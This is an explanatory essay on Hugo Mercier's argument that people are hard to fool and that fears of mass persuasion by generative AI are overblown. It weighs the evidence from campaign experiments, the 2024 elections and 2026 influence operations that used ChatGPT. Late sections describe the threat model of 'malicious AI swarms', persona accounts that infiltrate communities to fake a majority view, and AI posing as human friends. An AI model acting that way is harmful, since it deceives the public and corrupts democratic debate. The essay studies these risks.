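# Hugo Mercier's argument that fears of AI mass persuasion are overblown

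## Who Hugo Mercier is and why he thinks people are hard to fool

Hugo Mercier is a cognitive scientist who argues that people are much harder to fool than scholars and journalists tend to assume. He is a research director at the CNRS, France's national research organisation, and works at the Institut Jean Nicod in Paris. According to the institute, his research has two overlapping themes: how people reason, and epistemic vigilance, the mental abilities people use to judge a message by its source and content. With Dan Sperber he developed a theory that human reason evolved for social purposes, and he and his colleagues have tested its predictions on groups as different as two-year-olds and indigenous Maya. In *Not Born Yesterday*, Mercier (2020) presented the work on vigilance to general readers and argued that virtually all attempts at mass persuasion fail, whether by preachers, politicians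 or advertisers.

That argument has since become part of the debate about artificial intelligence. Many people fear that generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request) will let anyone mislead the public cheaply and convincingly. Mercier thinks this fear is overblown. He said so in a 2023 paper with Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, and again in a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a long-form podcast. Just before the interview, 1,400 experts, policymakers and industry leaders had told the World Economic Forum that misinformation and disinformation were the top global risk for the next two years, ahead of war. Mercier argues mainly from his view of the audience, and less from the limits of the technology.

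The book grew out of objections to an article on epistemic vigilance that Mercier and some colleagues had published about a decade earlier. Readers kept citing flat-earthers and Nazi voters as counterexamples, as Harkness (2020) reported after talking to him for the magazine UnHerd. He checked each case and found more evidence for his own side. Reviewers mostly liked the book. His page for it, *Why people are not as gullible as we think*, carries praise from *Nature*, *New Scientist* and the psychologists Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom, though an author's page is unlikely to include bad reviews. The most useful criticism is in Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review*, on an anthropology site. Its reviewer agreed that people aren't gullible but disputed that deception is therefore rare.

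### Why anyone listens at all

Mercier starts from an argument about animal signals that he credits to Richard Dawkins and a colleague. Communication lasts only if both senders and receivers gain from it on average. Senders who lost by it would evolve to stop sending. If the signals were mostly useless or deceptive, receivers would evolve to ignore them, much as animals that live in caves can lose their sight, so a species would not stay gullible for long.

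On this account, a message is worth believing when there is some guarantee that it is honest, and the two sides don't need to have shared interests. Some gazelles chased by a pack of dogs jump up and down on the spot, a display called stotting. A gazelle that is sick, old or has a broken leg can't do this, so the dogs can tell that one that does would probably outrun them. A pregnant mother and her foetus have far more in common, but the foetus has no honest way of showing how much food it needs and good reason to ask for more. Both sides release large amounts of hormones to counteract each other, and nothing gets communicated.

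Mercier thinks human ancestors started out wary of what others told them. He therefore disagrees with the starting point of the arms-race account, in which gullible listeners grew warier as liars grew cleverer. Chimpanzees have little reason to trust one another, and they usually ignore a person who points to help them find something. If the last ancestor they share with humans was like them, then humans began as sceptics and slowly became able to accept more, until they relied on other people's word for almost everything. They could take that risk because they checked what they were told. Mercier now prefers the name open vigilance for this reason, though he told 80,000 Hours that it is really just epistemic vigilance rebranded.

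If people believe by default and doubting takes effort, being tired or distracted should leave them open to anything. Mercier says the research instead finds that exhausted people stop changing their minds, as we would expect if doubt is the default. His extreme case is the Korean War, when captors starved and beat prisoners, kept them from sleeping and made them read Mao for hours on end, but converted almost none of them. He says the few who professed communism did it to stop the beatings and dropped it as soon as they could.

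The evolutionary argument has a gap, though, because natural selection would work against listeners who let others talk them out of their food, but not against those whose false beliefs do them no harm. Mercier more or less grants this, saying that people are less vigilant about beliefs that don't matter to them, and sensibly so. Many political beliefs are of this kind. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that voters can be wrong about policy without being worse off for it, because one vote almost never changes an election. Mercier broadly agrees, and adds that the public's sense of the economy has usually tracked real conditions closely. The evolutionary argument therefore supports the claim that people are hard to talk into things that hurt them personally, but most propaganda only tries to get people to adopt an opinion.

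### What people check

The most basic check is plausibility. Someone who hears that there is an elephant in the backyard compares this with what they know about elephants and backyards, and rejects it. People can still accept an implausible claim if somebody gives a good argument for it or if it comes from a person they trust.

Trust depends on whether a speaker is likely to know the truth and whether they have an incentive to tell it. A friend who saw a mutual acquaintance last week is a better source on her than one who hasn't seen her for a year. People have good reason not to believe their own brother at the poker table, where he can gain immediately by lying, but elsewhere he has a lot to lose by misleading them. People are also rather cautious about trusting others. When they guess the length of the Nile and then hear the guess of someone equally well informed, they move only about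 a third of the way toward it on average.

If a claim fails every check, people usually just keep the view they already had. Some psychologists have reported a "backfire effect", in which a correction makes people believe the error more strongly. Mercier knows of two documented cases, compared with dozens if not hundreds of experiments in which good evidence moved people in the right direction, though often not far enough.

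Passengers who see an advertisement on the subway don't know how competent the advertiser is, they suspect a conflict of interest, and the poster has no room for an argument. They can judge the message only by its plausibility, so it mostly works on people who already half believed it. Mercier thinks mass persuasion usually faces these obstacles and that they are the main reason it fails. A persuader who seemed competent and disinterested and had time to argue would avoid them, and chatbots may be able to meet all three conditions.

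People judge whether a claim is plausible by what they already believe, and Mercier thinks many famous delusions come from mistakes in those beliefs. He argues that bloodletting caught on because it is intuitive that a sick body has something bad in it that ought to come out, and that the elaborate theory came later to justify the practice. Around a third of the world's cultures have practised bloodletting, most of them without ever hearing of Galen, one of the ancient physicians whose persuasive books are usually said to explain why doctors bled patients for nearly two millennia. Mercier makes the same argument about vaccine refusal. Every society has a few percent of staunch opponents and a larger group of doubters, but their reasons vary widely: autism in one country, sterility in another, and in the early days of smallpox vaccination the fear of turning into a cow. If these stories caused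 the doubt, its level should vary as much as they do. He has no good explanation, however, for the popularity of homoeopathy in France, and when he asked for one in his book, no reader supplied it.

Mercier argues similarly about authority. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, ordinary people gave a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks because a scientist told them to. The usual figure is that about 60% continued to the end, but Mercier thinks this is inflated because participants who suspected a set-up were the most likely to continue. Orders alone did little, and the experimenter had to argue that science needed the results. Mercier accepts that some participants kept going even though they were visibly distraught.

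Deception sometimes gets past these checks. Mercier opens the book with the story of how he gave twenty euros to a stranger who posed as a doctor with a lost wallet. He explains that once he had accepted the man as a doctor, trusting him followed logically, and that calling someone a fraud to his face is awkward. The reviewer at Traditions of Conflict uses the story against him, arguing that every society has norms people are reluctant to challenge, and so offers openings to those who will exploit them. The reviewer cites sorcerers and secret societies throughout history, and the blacksmith clans of the Mande in West Africa, who go to great lengths to maintain other people's belief in their occult power (and generally believe in it themselves). The reviewer also draws on the anthropologist Manvir Singh, who argues that shamans competing to convince a wary audience develop increasingly elaborate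 performances.

This is a good objection. The sender-and-receiver argument only requires that people benefit from listening on average, so a great deal of lying could still benefit the liars. Singh's account of shamans also brings back a kind of arms race, which can start without gullible ancestors because vigilance itself produces better deceivers. The reviewer gives examples but no count, so we don't know how common successful deception is. When Wiblin asked Mercier for a consistent weakness in human judgement, he said people often fail to notice that several informants all got their information from the same place, and so they treat one opinion as many. He was thinking of tradition, with each generation repeating the last, but a network of fake accounts would exploit the same weakness.

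### What arguments can do

The other half of Mercier's work explains why argument is the strongest way to get people to accept something they find implausible. He and Sperber developed the argumentative theory of reasoning, which holds that reasoning evolved so that people could justify themselves, convince others and judge other people's arguments. Most psychologists have instead treated reasoning as a private tool for correcting hasty intuitions, but people mostly use it to find support for what they already think. That bias makes sense if reasoning evolved partly for persuading others. Mercier and Sperber told ProSocial World (2018) that people are lazy and biased when they produce reasons but much more demanding when they evaluate someone else's. It follows that people should reason poorly alone and well with others who disagree with them. Mercier argued in a 2016 review that the more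 people disagree, the more of their reasoning goes into evaluating arguments, and the better the outcome.

Trouche, Sander and Mercier tested this with a puzzle in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014). Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people say there is no way to tell, because they aren't told whether Linda is married. The right answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her, and he is married.

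Students at the University of Neuchâtel tackled the puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five. Of the 87 in the analysis, 22% got it right alone and 63% after discussion. Eleven groups had at least one member who already knew the answer, and all eleven adopted it, five of them after a single person had talked round peers who all agreed with each other. (The researchers left out one more group, which had a correct member but decided that widowers and people in civil unions muddied the question.)

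Confidence does not seem to explain why the students who were right persuaded the others, since in four of the eleven groups the most confident member had a wrong answer. A separate online experiment removed social pressure by showing each person one short written argument from an anonymous stranger. Of 166 people who had given the usual wrong answer, 65 (39%) switched to the right one. None of the 19 who had understood the puzzle were persuaded by an argument against the right answer. Discussion seems to matter in larger groups too. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* that the right answer to a reasoning problem spread when people could argue about it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

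An obvious objection is that nobody cares about Linda. Mercier's favourite reply is the example of the mathematician Kurt Gödel. Bertrand Russell, David Hilbert and others had spent years looking for simple logical foundations for mathematics, and Mercier says they gave up at once when Gödel's incompleteness theorems showed that the project could not succeed. The example answers the objection about caring, but Gödel had a proof, and hardly anyone has one in an argument about immigration or taxes. Mercier (2025) states the theory more carefully in *Reasoning and Argumentation*, saying that discussion improves a group's performance when its members have common incentives but disagree about something. A political campaign and its audience often lack common incentives.

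### The record of mass persuasion

If all this is right, campaigns that broadcast short messages to strangers should persuade few people. The objection people raise most often against Mercier is Nazi propaganda. According to Harkness, he answers that speeches and propaganda did not win most Germans over, and that demagogues generally succeed by taking up ideas that are already popular or by repression, with propaganda serving more to display power than to convince. Some historians lean towards the same view. *To Constantly Swim against the Tide Is Suicide*, a chapter in a volume on the audiences of Nazism, treats the party's rise after 1929 as a prime example of how little influence the mass media have, because readers of anti-Nazi newspapers voted for Hitler. That is decent evidence against the power of newspapers but weaker evidence that Nazi persuasion failed, since something won those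 readers over.

Elections in the United States allow a cleaner test, because researchers can randomly choose who hears from a campaign. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) pooled 40 existing field experiments and added nine studies of their own. In the earlier experiments, the average estimated effect of contact within two months of a general election was 0.13 percentage points on vote choice (95% confidence interval: −0.29 to 0.55). The best guess is therefore that contact changes the vote of about one voter in 800, and the most optimistic estimate is about one in 175.

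The two political scientists ran all nine of their own studies with an organisation that sends canvassers door to door, because talking in person might persuade voters better than leaflets. In most of these studies the canvassers gave some voters a pitch for a candidate and others an unrelated message, and later surveys compared the two groups. With these results included, personal contact late in a general election had an average effect of 0.58 points, and the interval again included zero (−0.50 to 1.66).

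There were exceptions. The same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in a 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, and the average effect in votes on ballot measures was 3.2 points. Early contact in general elections often worked too, but the effect wore off. In one study of state legislative races, mailers sent months ahead raised support by 3 points, but the gain was gone when the researchers asked again closer to the election. The same mailers had no clear effect when sent late. Kalla and Broockman explain the pattern by party labels and competing information. Near a general election, voters know each candidate's party and have already heard as much as they care to, while in a primary or ballot measure they have no party label to go on.

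People with firm prior beliefs barely moved, which fits Mercier's theory rather well. But where people knew little to begin with, ordinary campaigning shifted several voters in a hundred, which is enough to decide a close vote and fits his slogan less well. The experiments show that one more message in the last weeks hardly ever wins over a partisan. They don't measure what happens when candidates change their positions or the media tell a different story, and a whole campaign may have cumulative effects that no single visit reveals.

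### Beliefs that people only profess

Any theory that people are vigilant about what they are told has to account for those who say the earth is flat. Mercier does so by distinguishing intuitive beliefs from reflective ones. Intuitive beliefs come from perception, simple inference or simple testimony, and they guide action. A man who sees a desk walks around it, and if his wife says she will be home tonight, he plans his evening accordingly. Reflective beliefs, such as Mercier's certainty that the earth is spinning at great speed, can be held just as confidently but have little effect on behaviour.

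His best example is the conspiracy theorist who isn't afraid. An employee who catches the boss shredding documents has good evidence of a real conspiracy, and will naturally keep quiet or, at most, contact a journalist anonymously. In Pakistan, where people know intuitively that the security services commit crimes, nobody organises a conference about it. But people who say that an all-powerful CIA carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001 will tell anybody, and they show no sign of expecting the CIA to come for them. They would be terrified if they believed in their conspiracy the way the employee believes in the boss's.

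Mercier thinks people often profess such a belief because they benefit from doing so. It can make them feel better informed than the experts and raise their standing among fellow believers. An outrageous claim can also prove loyalty to a group, because someone who has disgusted everybody outside it has no other group to turn to. He gives a similar explanation for the North Korean official who announced that the country's leader could teleport. When everyone at court flatters the dictator, only ridiculous flattery stands out. He admits that both explanations are hypothetical.

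Wiblin suggested to Mercier that this might look like a bait-and-switch, because it exempts the sillier beliefs from the test, and Mercier largely accepted the point. The argument is at some risk of circularity. If every false belief that people act on counts as a rare failure, and every one they don't act on counts as merely reflective, it is hard to say what would count as evidence of gullibility. The test of fear helps, because it gives an independent sign of which kind of belief someone holds. But a belief that makes no practical difference to each person who holds it can still do damage when many people hold it. Wiblin gave opposition to nuclear power as an example, and Mercier agreed. Individuals lose nothing by opposing it, but Mercier thinks public opinion plausibly helped push countries such as Germany to close their reactors, and that thousands of people died from the coal plants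 that ran instead.

### Old minds and new media

Human vigilance evolved among people who knew each other and would meet again. Today strangers send messages by the million, some with the help of professional researchers, and few will ever have to face the people they mislead. Wiblin and the reviewer at Traditions of Conflict both challenge Mercier on this point. Wiblin compares the problem to diet, where instincts that once led people to good food are a poor guide to a snack that thousands of food scientists have worked on.

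Mercier agrees that the mismatch is real but thinks people overrate it. Even with endless cheap calories available, he says, most overweight people eat only about 10% more than they need. With information, he expects the mismatch mainly to make people too stubborn, because a person who can't tell where a message comes from, and can't question the sender, does well to ignore whatever clashes with what they already think. People who refuse vaccines or believe the last American election was stolen have all heard the correct version somewhere, and he thinks their mistake was rejecting it.

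Much of this is right, and it usefully corrects the idea that the public will believe anything. But rejecting the truth often means accepting a falsehood. Someone who rejects the official result of an election usually believes another account of who won, and got at least part of it from someone else. Some propagandists also don't need people to believe them. If they can get people to distrust election officials, doctors and newspapers all at once, those people will stubbornly reject what these sources tell them, even when it is true.

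## The 2023 paper on generative AI and misinformation

If people are as hard to fool as Mercier thinks, making falsehoods easier to produce should change little. Simon, Altay and Mercier applied this reasoning to generative AI in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), when headlines were warning of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". They considered fears that AI would produce more misinformation, make it more convincing and tailor it to each reader, and concluded that the effects would be modest at best. The paper is a short commentary with no new data, so its case depends on the research it cites and the soundness of its reasoning.

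### Supply and demand

On quantity, the paper's main claim is that demand, not supply, limits how much misinformation people consume. The internet already holds far more of it than anyone looks at, and it is rarely behind a paywall. Yet the average user consumes very little, while a small group of very active users consumes most of it. These users have the same access as everyone else, but they tend to distrust institutions or to be strong partisans, and they go looking for misinformation. Conspiracy theories are about equally easy to find everywhere, but more popular in more corrupt countries. Extra supply would matter only if many people wanted misinformation and couldn't find any, which is hard to believe.

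The other limit is attention. A false story has no effect until somebody sees it, and AI does not give people more time to read.

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that a state-backed propaganda campaign published more articles after it adopted AI, with no detectable loss of credibility among survey participants. AI increased the supply of propaganda in this case, but the finding doesn't show whether anyone outside the survey read the extra articles.

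The demand argument is weaker where people have little other information. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a review of AI and elections, Simon and Altay (2025) accept that AI content could have a stronger effect where few other messages circulate. That fits the field experiments on American campaigns, in which persuasion worked best on voters who knew little about their choice.

### Better fakes

"Misinformation reloaded?" argues that generative AI's ability to improve the quality of fakes matters little because convincing fakes were already easy to make. Photoshop has existed for decades, and people who spread misinformation often don't use it because an old photograph with a false caption is enough. Polish may even make a picture less effective if it looks less authentic. Most people also get their news from the same few mainstream outlets, so they wouldn't see the improved fakes.

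In two experiments with 1,223 participants, *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* found that a misleading article written by AI swayed people's reasoning whether they thought a human or an AI had written it. Warning people about AI beforehand lowered their general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence, whereas debunking the article afterwards did. These results fit poorly with Mercier's theory that people protect themselves partly by judging the source, though the effect of debunking supports his view that good counterarguments work.

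Finally, on quality, the authors argue that AI also helps reliable news, for instance by making some of a journalist's work easier. Because misinformation is so rare, they say, its appeal would have to increase 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable content to "tip the scales".

### Where "20 to 100 times" comes from

The paper cites Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, for this figure. The earlier paper doesn't contain it, but it does contain the numbers needed to work it out. Suppose misinformation makes up a share *m* of the news people consume. If AI raises consumption of misinformation by *x* percent and of reliable news by *y* percent, the extra misinformation is *m* times *x*, and the extra reliable news is (1 − *m*) times *y*. The two are equal when

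*x*/*y* = (1 − *m*)/*m*.

Acerbi, Altay and Mercier use 5% as their baseline for *m* and treat 1% to 5% as the realistic range. The ratio is 95/5, or 19, at 5% and 99/1, or 99, at 1%, which gives a rounded range of 20 to 100. The figure probably comes from this calculation, although the 2022 paper also has a simulation in which misinformation takes over only if accepting it increases its own spread about a hundred times more strongly than accepting reliable news does.

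The main model in that paper shows how much depends on the low share. Simulated people accept 60% of the reliable news they meet and 30% of the misinformation, and their score is the reliable items they accept minus the false ones, as a percentage of all news. At the baseline that is 57 − 1.5, or 55.5. Even if nobody accepted any misinformation again, the score would rise by only 1.5. The authors report that getting people to accept 61% of reliable news instead of 60% would do about as much good. (Multiplying the averages gives 1.6 percentage points instead of one, but the lesson is the same.)

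The ratio is less reassuring than it sounds because it compares two increases, so it depends on how much reliable news gains. If AI made reliable news 1% more appealing, misinformation would need to become only 19% more appealing for the extra misinformation to match the extra reliable news. If reliable news gained nothing, any increase in the appeal of misinformation would shift the balance toward misinformation. In the 2023 paper, Mercier and his co-authors say they know of no argument for such a massive imbalance, but Simon and Altay later supplied part of one. They assume that cheaper high-quality content will help producers of misinformation proportionally more than reliable publishers, because newsrooms have reputations to protect and more money to begin with.

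Misinformation's low starting share is the stronger argument. If misinformation became twice as appealing while the appeal of reliable news stayed the same, its share would rise only from 5% to about 9.5%. It would have to become 19 times as appealing to match reliable news. Even a 9.5% share would mean a worse news diet, though, and misinformation can do harm at a share below that of reliable news.

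The estimate of 1% to 5% counts only news from sources known to be unreliable, so it leaves out memes, group chats and people's own posts. It is also an average, and for somebody who gets half their news from such sources, the ratio of unreliable to reliable news is 1. The model counts every item equally, although a single false story could do extraordinary damage. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier reply that a piece of reliable information could counter each false one, so accepting the correction would do as much good as accepting the falsehood would do harm. This works only if the correction reaches the same people in time.

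### Calling real evidence fake

Convincing fakes also let people with something to hide dismiss real evidence as fabricated, an advantage researchers call the "liar's dividend". Simon, Altay and Mercier accept that there is limited evidence that it works for politicians, but deny that it depends on AI. Donald Trump was already questioning the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" tape in 2017. They think an audience's politics and its existing trust in the speaker matter more than whether AI could plausibly have faked the evidence.

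During the 2024 American presidential campaign, a claim went viral that Kamala Harris's photographs of a large crowd had to be fake because the side of her plane didn't reflect the crowd. The Atlantic Council (2024), a think tank, explained that the plane was angled away from the crowd, and that thousands of people had been there, including journalists with their own cameras. Such a claim is easy to refute, but it would be harder to verify a recording of a private conversation, which few people could have witnessed.

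Mercier's view that people err mostly by rejecting the truth gives some reason to take the risk of AI making people distrust true information more seriously than Simon and Altay do. They cite a meta-analysis covering 40 countries and more than 194,000 participants, which found that people are good at telling true news from false but too sceptical of true news. AI gives people another reason to doubt true news. In a small German experiment that the review also describes, seeing one deepfake (a realistic AI-made video or recording) lowered the credibility people gave to all types of media, even after they learned that it was fake. Nobody followed up to see whether this lasted. Simon and Altay expect people to rely more on sources they trust, but this works well only if those sources are reliable.

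### Delivering the message

Generative AI can write a different message for every voter, but Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that it doesn't lower the cost of getting each message to the right person, which remains the bottleneck. They add that microtargeting has small effects that vary with the context, and that language models have no direct information about the person reading.

The claim about the information models have about users is out of date. By 2025 some chatbots stored their users' preferences, and researchers had shown that GPT-4 and similar models could guess people's locations and occupations from their Reddit posts. Simon and Altay acknowledge this but point out that tailoring seems to add little. In one set of experiments, GPT-4's messages were persuasive, but the microtargeted ones were not measurably more persuasive than the generic ones. However, these experiments tested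 single written messages, and a conversation gives a persuader much more information to use.

Exposure alone doesn't seem to do much either. In one experiment covered by the review, about 1.7 million persuadable American voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. The experiment tested ordinary online advertising, which people are used to ignoring.

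### What the paper set aside

A footnote raises the possibility that AI could befriend people at scale, for example by messaging them on social media while posing as a human, and then feed them misinformation. The paper calls this entirely speculative and does not discuss it. This omission is unfortunate because a trusted correspondent already has the person's attention, so the argument about how hard it is to reach people mostly stops applying.

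Two years later, Simon and Altay discussed relationships with AI. They doubt that intense attachment to chatbots will become common, and note that people who do get attached still know they are talking to a machine. They also argue that romantic partners rarely convert each other politically, and doubt that a chatbot would do better. This comparison is not very convincing because, according to the review itself, people tend to choose partners who already agree with them, so there are few views to change. The point that users know they are talking to a machine also doesn't apply to the footnote's scenario, in which the victim believes the machine is a person.

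In the 2023 paper, Mercier and his co-authors also set aside the errors that AI makes without anyone intending to deceive. They saw no clear way for these to spread from well-meaning users and become a significant risk to society. In tests in February 2024, five models often gave inaccurate or misleading answers to questions about the American election, although a study of the British election that year found somewhat better results. Simon and Altay reply in their review that friends and relatives get things wrong all the time and people cope. But a popular chatbot may repeat the same mistake to many people, whereas friends make different ones. Simon and Altay concede that chatbots could do harm by replacing better sources, but add that they are probably more accurate than some of the sources people use now.

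The paper draws its evidence mostly from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and acknowledges that it can't rule out larger harm elsewhere. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues consider Africa, particularly Mali and Ethiopia, where armed conflict and distrust of institutions make manipulation harder to counter. Only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide, and radio is still the most widely used news source in the 38 African countries that one survey covered. This limits how many people an online campaign can reach directly. But those who are online include many of the journalists, officials and religious leaders who shape what everybody else hears. A false claim could therefore spread from a phone to a radio talk show and reach people who will never see a correction posted online.

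### The elections of 2024

Nearly half the world's population had the chance to vote in 2023 and 2024, so the forecast soon faced a test. Simon and Altay collected counts from several countries:

| Where | What the count covered | How much involved AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | Fewer than two dozen, about 1% |
| Bangladesh | Content that professional fact-checkers examined | 1.9% (deepfakes only) |
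| United States | Examples of election misinformation from the News Literacy Project | About 6% |
| United Kingdom | Viral AI disinformation or deepfakes in the general election | 16 cases |
| EU and France | Viral cases in the two elections combined | 11 cases |
| Meta's platforms worldwide | Fact-checked misinformation | Less than 1% |

The predicted surge in AI misinformation did not happen. Politicians and other prominent people continued to spread falsehoods by the usual methods, and much of the AI content was satire, entertainment or openly partisan imagery. India and Bangladesh are useful cases because they are not among the wealthy democracies that the 2023 paper relied on. A study of South Africa also found little AI content, most of it crude.

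These counts can only include content that somebody recognised as AI-generated. Fact-checkers can often identify a fake video, but an ordinary-looking post written by a language model may show no sign of its origin. The figures are therefore better evidence about deepfakes than about AI-written text.

One well-timed fake could also matter even if the total number is low. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake audio clip that appeared to implicate the pro-European candidate in electoral fraud went viral, and a pro-Russian candidate won. Simon and Altay say the clip's effect is unclear and that social divisions, distrust and pro-Russian feeling probably explain both its popularity and the result. That's plausible, but we can't know how the election would have gone without the clip. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* agreed that AI had changed less than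 people first expected, but warned of last-minute attempts to keep voters at home and of invented events that are hard to debunk.

Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on elections but not subtler ones. This seems about right for 2024. They were assessing their own forecast, but American intelligence agencies similarly wrote in September 2024 that AI had sped up parts of foreign influence operations without revolutionising them.

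### Two campaigns from 2026

*Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, an OpenAI report from October 2026, provides more recent evidence from a Russian and an Iranian campaign that used ChatGPT. Antoniuk (2026) described both campaigns for The Record, a cybersecurity news site, in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They recruited local people, who apparently did honest research without knowing who employed them and seem to have produced much of what the centre published. The operators used ChatGPT to help write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread widely enough for fact-checkers and officials to deny them. Huo (2026) reported in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT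 for influence campaigns* that the operators also used the chatbot to update their bosses.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under these names in roughly a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies.

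Simon, Altay and Mercier would have predicted that the comments would fail, since AI made them almost effortless to produce but couldn't make anybody read them. The articles did better because they appeared in real publications that already had audiences. The 2023 paper needs some correction here, because ChatGPT also made it easier to reach those audiences. It polished the long articles and prepared the pitches, which helped the operators get past the editors.

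OpenAI said both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. That supports the sceptics, though OpenAI can only report on campaigns it catches. An official denial shows that a claim spread, but it doesn't show that many people believed it.

### Swarms and other replies

Few published works seem to respond to the 2023 paper by name. The most relevant challenge is *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), whose 21 authors include the philosopher Nick Bostrom and several leading misinformation researchers. It doesn't cite the 2023 paper, but it disputes the idea that reaching people will remain the bottleneck.

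Schroeder, Cha and colleagues concede that when Russia's Internet Research Agency tried to influence Americans on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. They attribute the lack of effect to the limits of human labour, blunt messages and slow learning, and argue that a "swarm" of AI agents would have none of these limits. One operator could run thousands of accounts, each with its own personality and memory. The accounts would join online communities, stay for months and test which messages work. Together they could make a fringe opinion look like the majority view.

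This objection is stronger than the usual one about a flood of fake news because it doesn't require anyone to find a particular message convincing. It relies on people's habit of mistaking one source for many, a weakness Mercier acknowledges.

Simon and Altay have not answered this objection directly. They come closest in their 2025 review, where they argue that people rely on sources they already trust, that AI can hardly make an unknown source more trustworthy, and that platforms frequently detect and expose large influence operations. The point about trust is reasonable for a new account with no history, but less convincing for one that has spent a year being helpful in a parents' group. Detection also gets harder when accounts no longer post the same text at the same time.

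Still, the swarm argument is so far a forecast. It also isn't obvious that a lack of labour limited the Russian operation in 2016, because adding accounts doesn't by itself make anyone follow them. In October 2026 Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, whose lead author also led the swarm paper, wrote that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed teams to come first, with people supplying local knowledge and credibility while AI handles translation and volume.

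## Whether misinformation changes what people do

Besides arguing that people see little misinformation, Simon, Altay and Mercier think that those who consume it mostly already hold the attitudes it supports, so more of it would do little to change how they act. Mercier and Altay had earlier addressed the common fear that rumours and conspiracy theories drive people to do costly things in *Do Cultural Misbeliefs Cause Costly Behavior?* (2022).

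Mercier defended the premise in 2024, when Borel and Rothschild had him debate Sander van der Linden, a social psychologist at Cambridge, in *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?*, a podcast episode for the magazine Undark. Mercier argued that demand for misinformation comes first. Parents who already dislike vaccination look for a reason to refuse it, and people who want their neighbours' territory think up reasons to attack them, with or without propaganda. Van der Linden agreed that people seek out what confirms their views, but asked where those views come from, since nobody wakes up one day thinking that Jews control the media. Mercier's boldest claim was that only people's interests and prior attitudes matter. If he is right, two people with the same interests and attitudes should act alike even if one has seen far more misinformation.

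### Why so few people share fake news

Mercier's own experiments with Altay mostly concern an earlier step, whether people share false stories. People who invent news can make it as entertaining as they like. One popular fake story from 2018, for example, described a lottery winner dumping $200,000 worth of manure on his former boss's lawn. Yet only about 10% of American Facebook users shared any fake news during the 2016 election. In *Why do so few people share fake news?*, Altay, Hacquin and Mercier (2020) suspected that people were protecting their reputations.

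In the first experiment, 1,040 Americans read three or four stories from a single invented source, either a news outlet or an acquaintance. They then rated on seven-point scales how reliable the source was and how likely they were to pay attention to it again. Adding one fake story to three real ones lowered trust in the source by 0.98 points, while adding one real story to three fake ones raised it by only 0.30. A second experiment, with 1,532 people, used political stories. A fake story lowered trust by about as much (0.95 points) even when it flattered the reader's own party.

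The other two experiments asked social media users how much they would want to be paid to share a story. On average, about two thirds of the 469 people in the third experiment wanted at least $10 to share a fake one, even if it favoured their side. They asked for less when the story would be shared with the same contacts from an anonymous account, so reputation seems to matter.

The fourth experiment, with 142 people and news about COVID-19, also included real stories. On average, 71% of people wanted payment to share a fake story, and 57% wanted it to share a real one. Most of the reluctance therefore seems to be about sharing news at all, since a story being fake adds only about 15 percentage points. The question was also hypothetical, and Altay and colleagues recommend checking the answers against what people actually share.

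The reputational penalty depends on people recognising that a story is fake. A pre-test had confirmed that participants found the fake stories less accurate than the real ones, and Altay and colleagues note that people who believe a story have no reason to fear sharing it. They also expect fake news to do better where people can post anonymously. An operator with thousands of disposable accounts has little reputation to lose, so the penalty deters propagandists much less than ordinary users. It also does not affect what people do in private, since parents can refuse a vaccine without posting about it.

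### Symptom or cause

*Why misinformation must not be ignored* (Ecker, Tay et al., 2025), published in *American Psychologist*, argues against two claims: that misinformation is too rare to worry about, and that it has no causal influence on important political or behavioural outcomes. Ecker, Tay and colleagues, including van der Linden, reviewed the literature and concluded that misinformation is fairly common under reasonably inclusive definitions and does affect important beliefs and behaviour.

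Altay and Mercier (2026), in *Misinformation is a symptom*, agree that nobody should ignore misinformation, and that it shapes the specific form false beliefs take. Without it, a parent who distrusts vaccines might not say that they cause autism. But Altay and Mercier deny that misinformation is the cause when such a parent refuses a vaccine. They trace both the false belief and the behaviour to deeper problems such as polarisation and widespread mistrust. Distrustful parents would then be more likely both to believe the autism story and to refuse the vaccine, so the two would go together even if the story affected nobody's decision.

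Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause*, replied that causation can run in both directions, and that researchers should count indirect effects as well as direct ones. For instance, distrust makes people more likely to believe misinformation, which can then deepen their distrust. Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2024) had already granted in a preprint of the original article that misinformation can also be a symptom, so the reply's acknowledgement of this was not a new concession.

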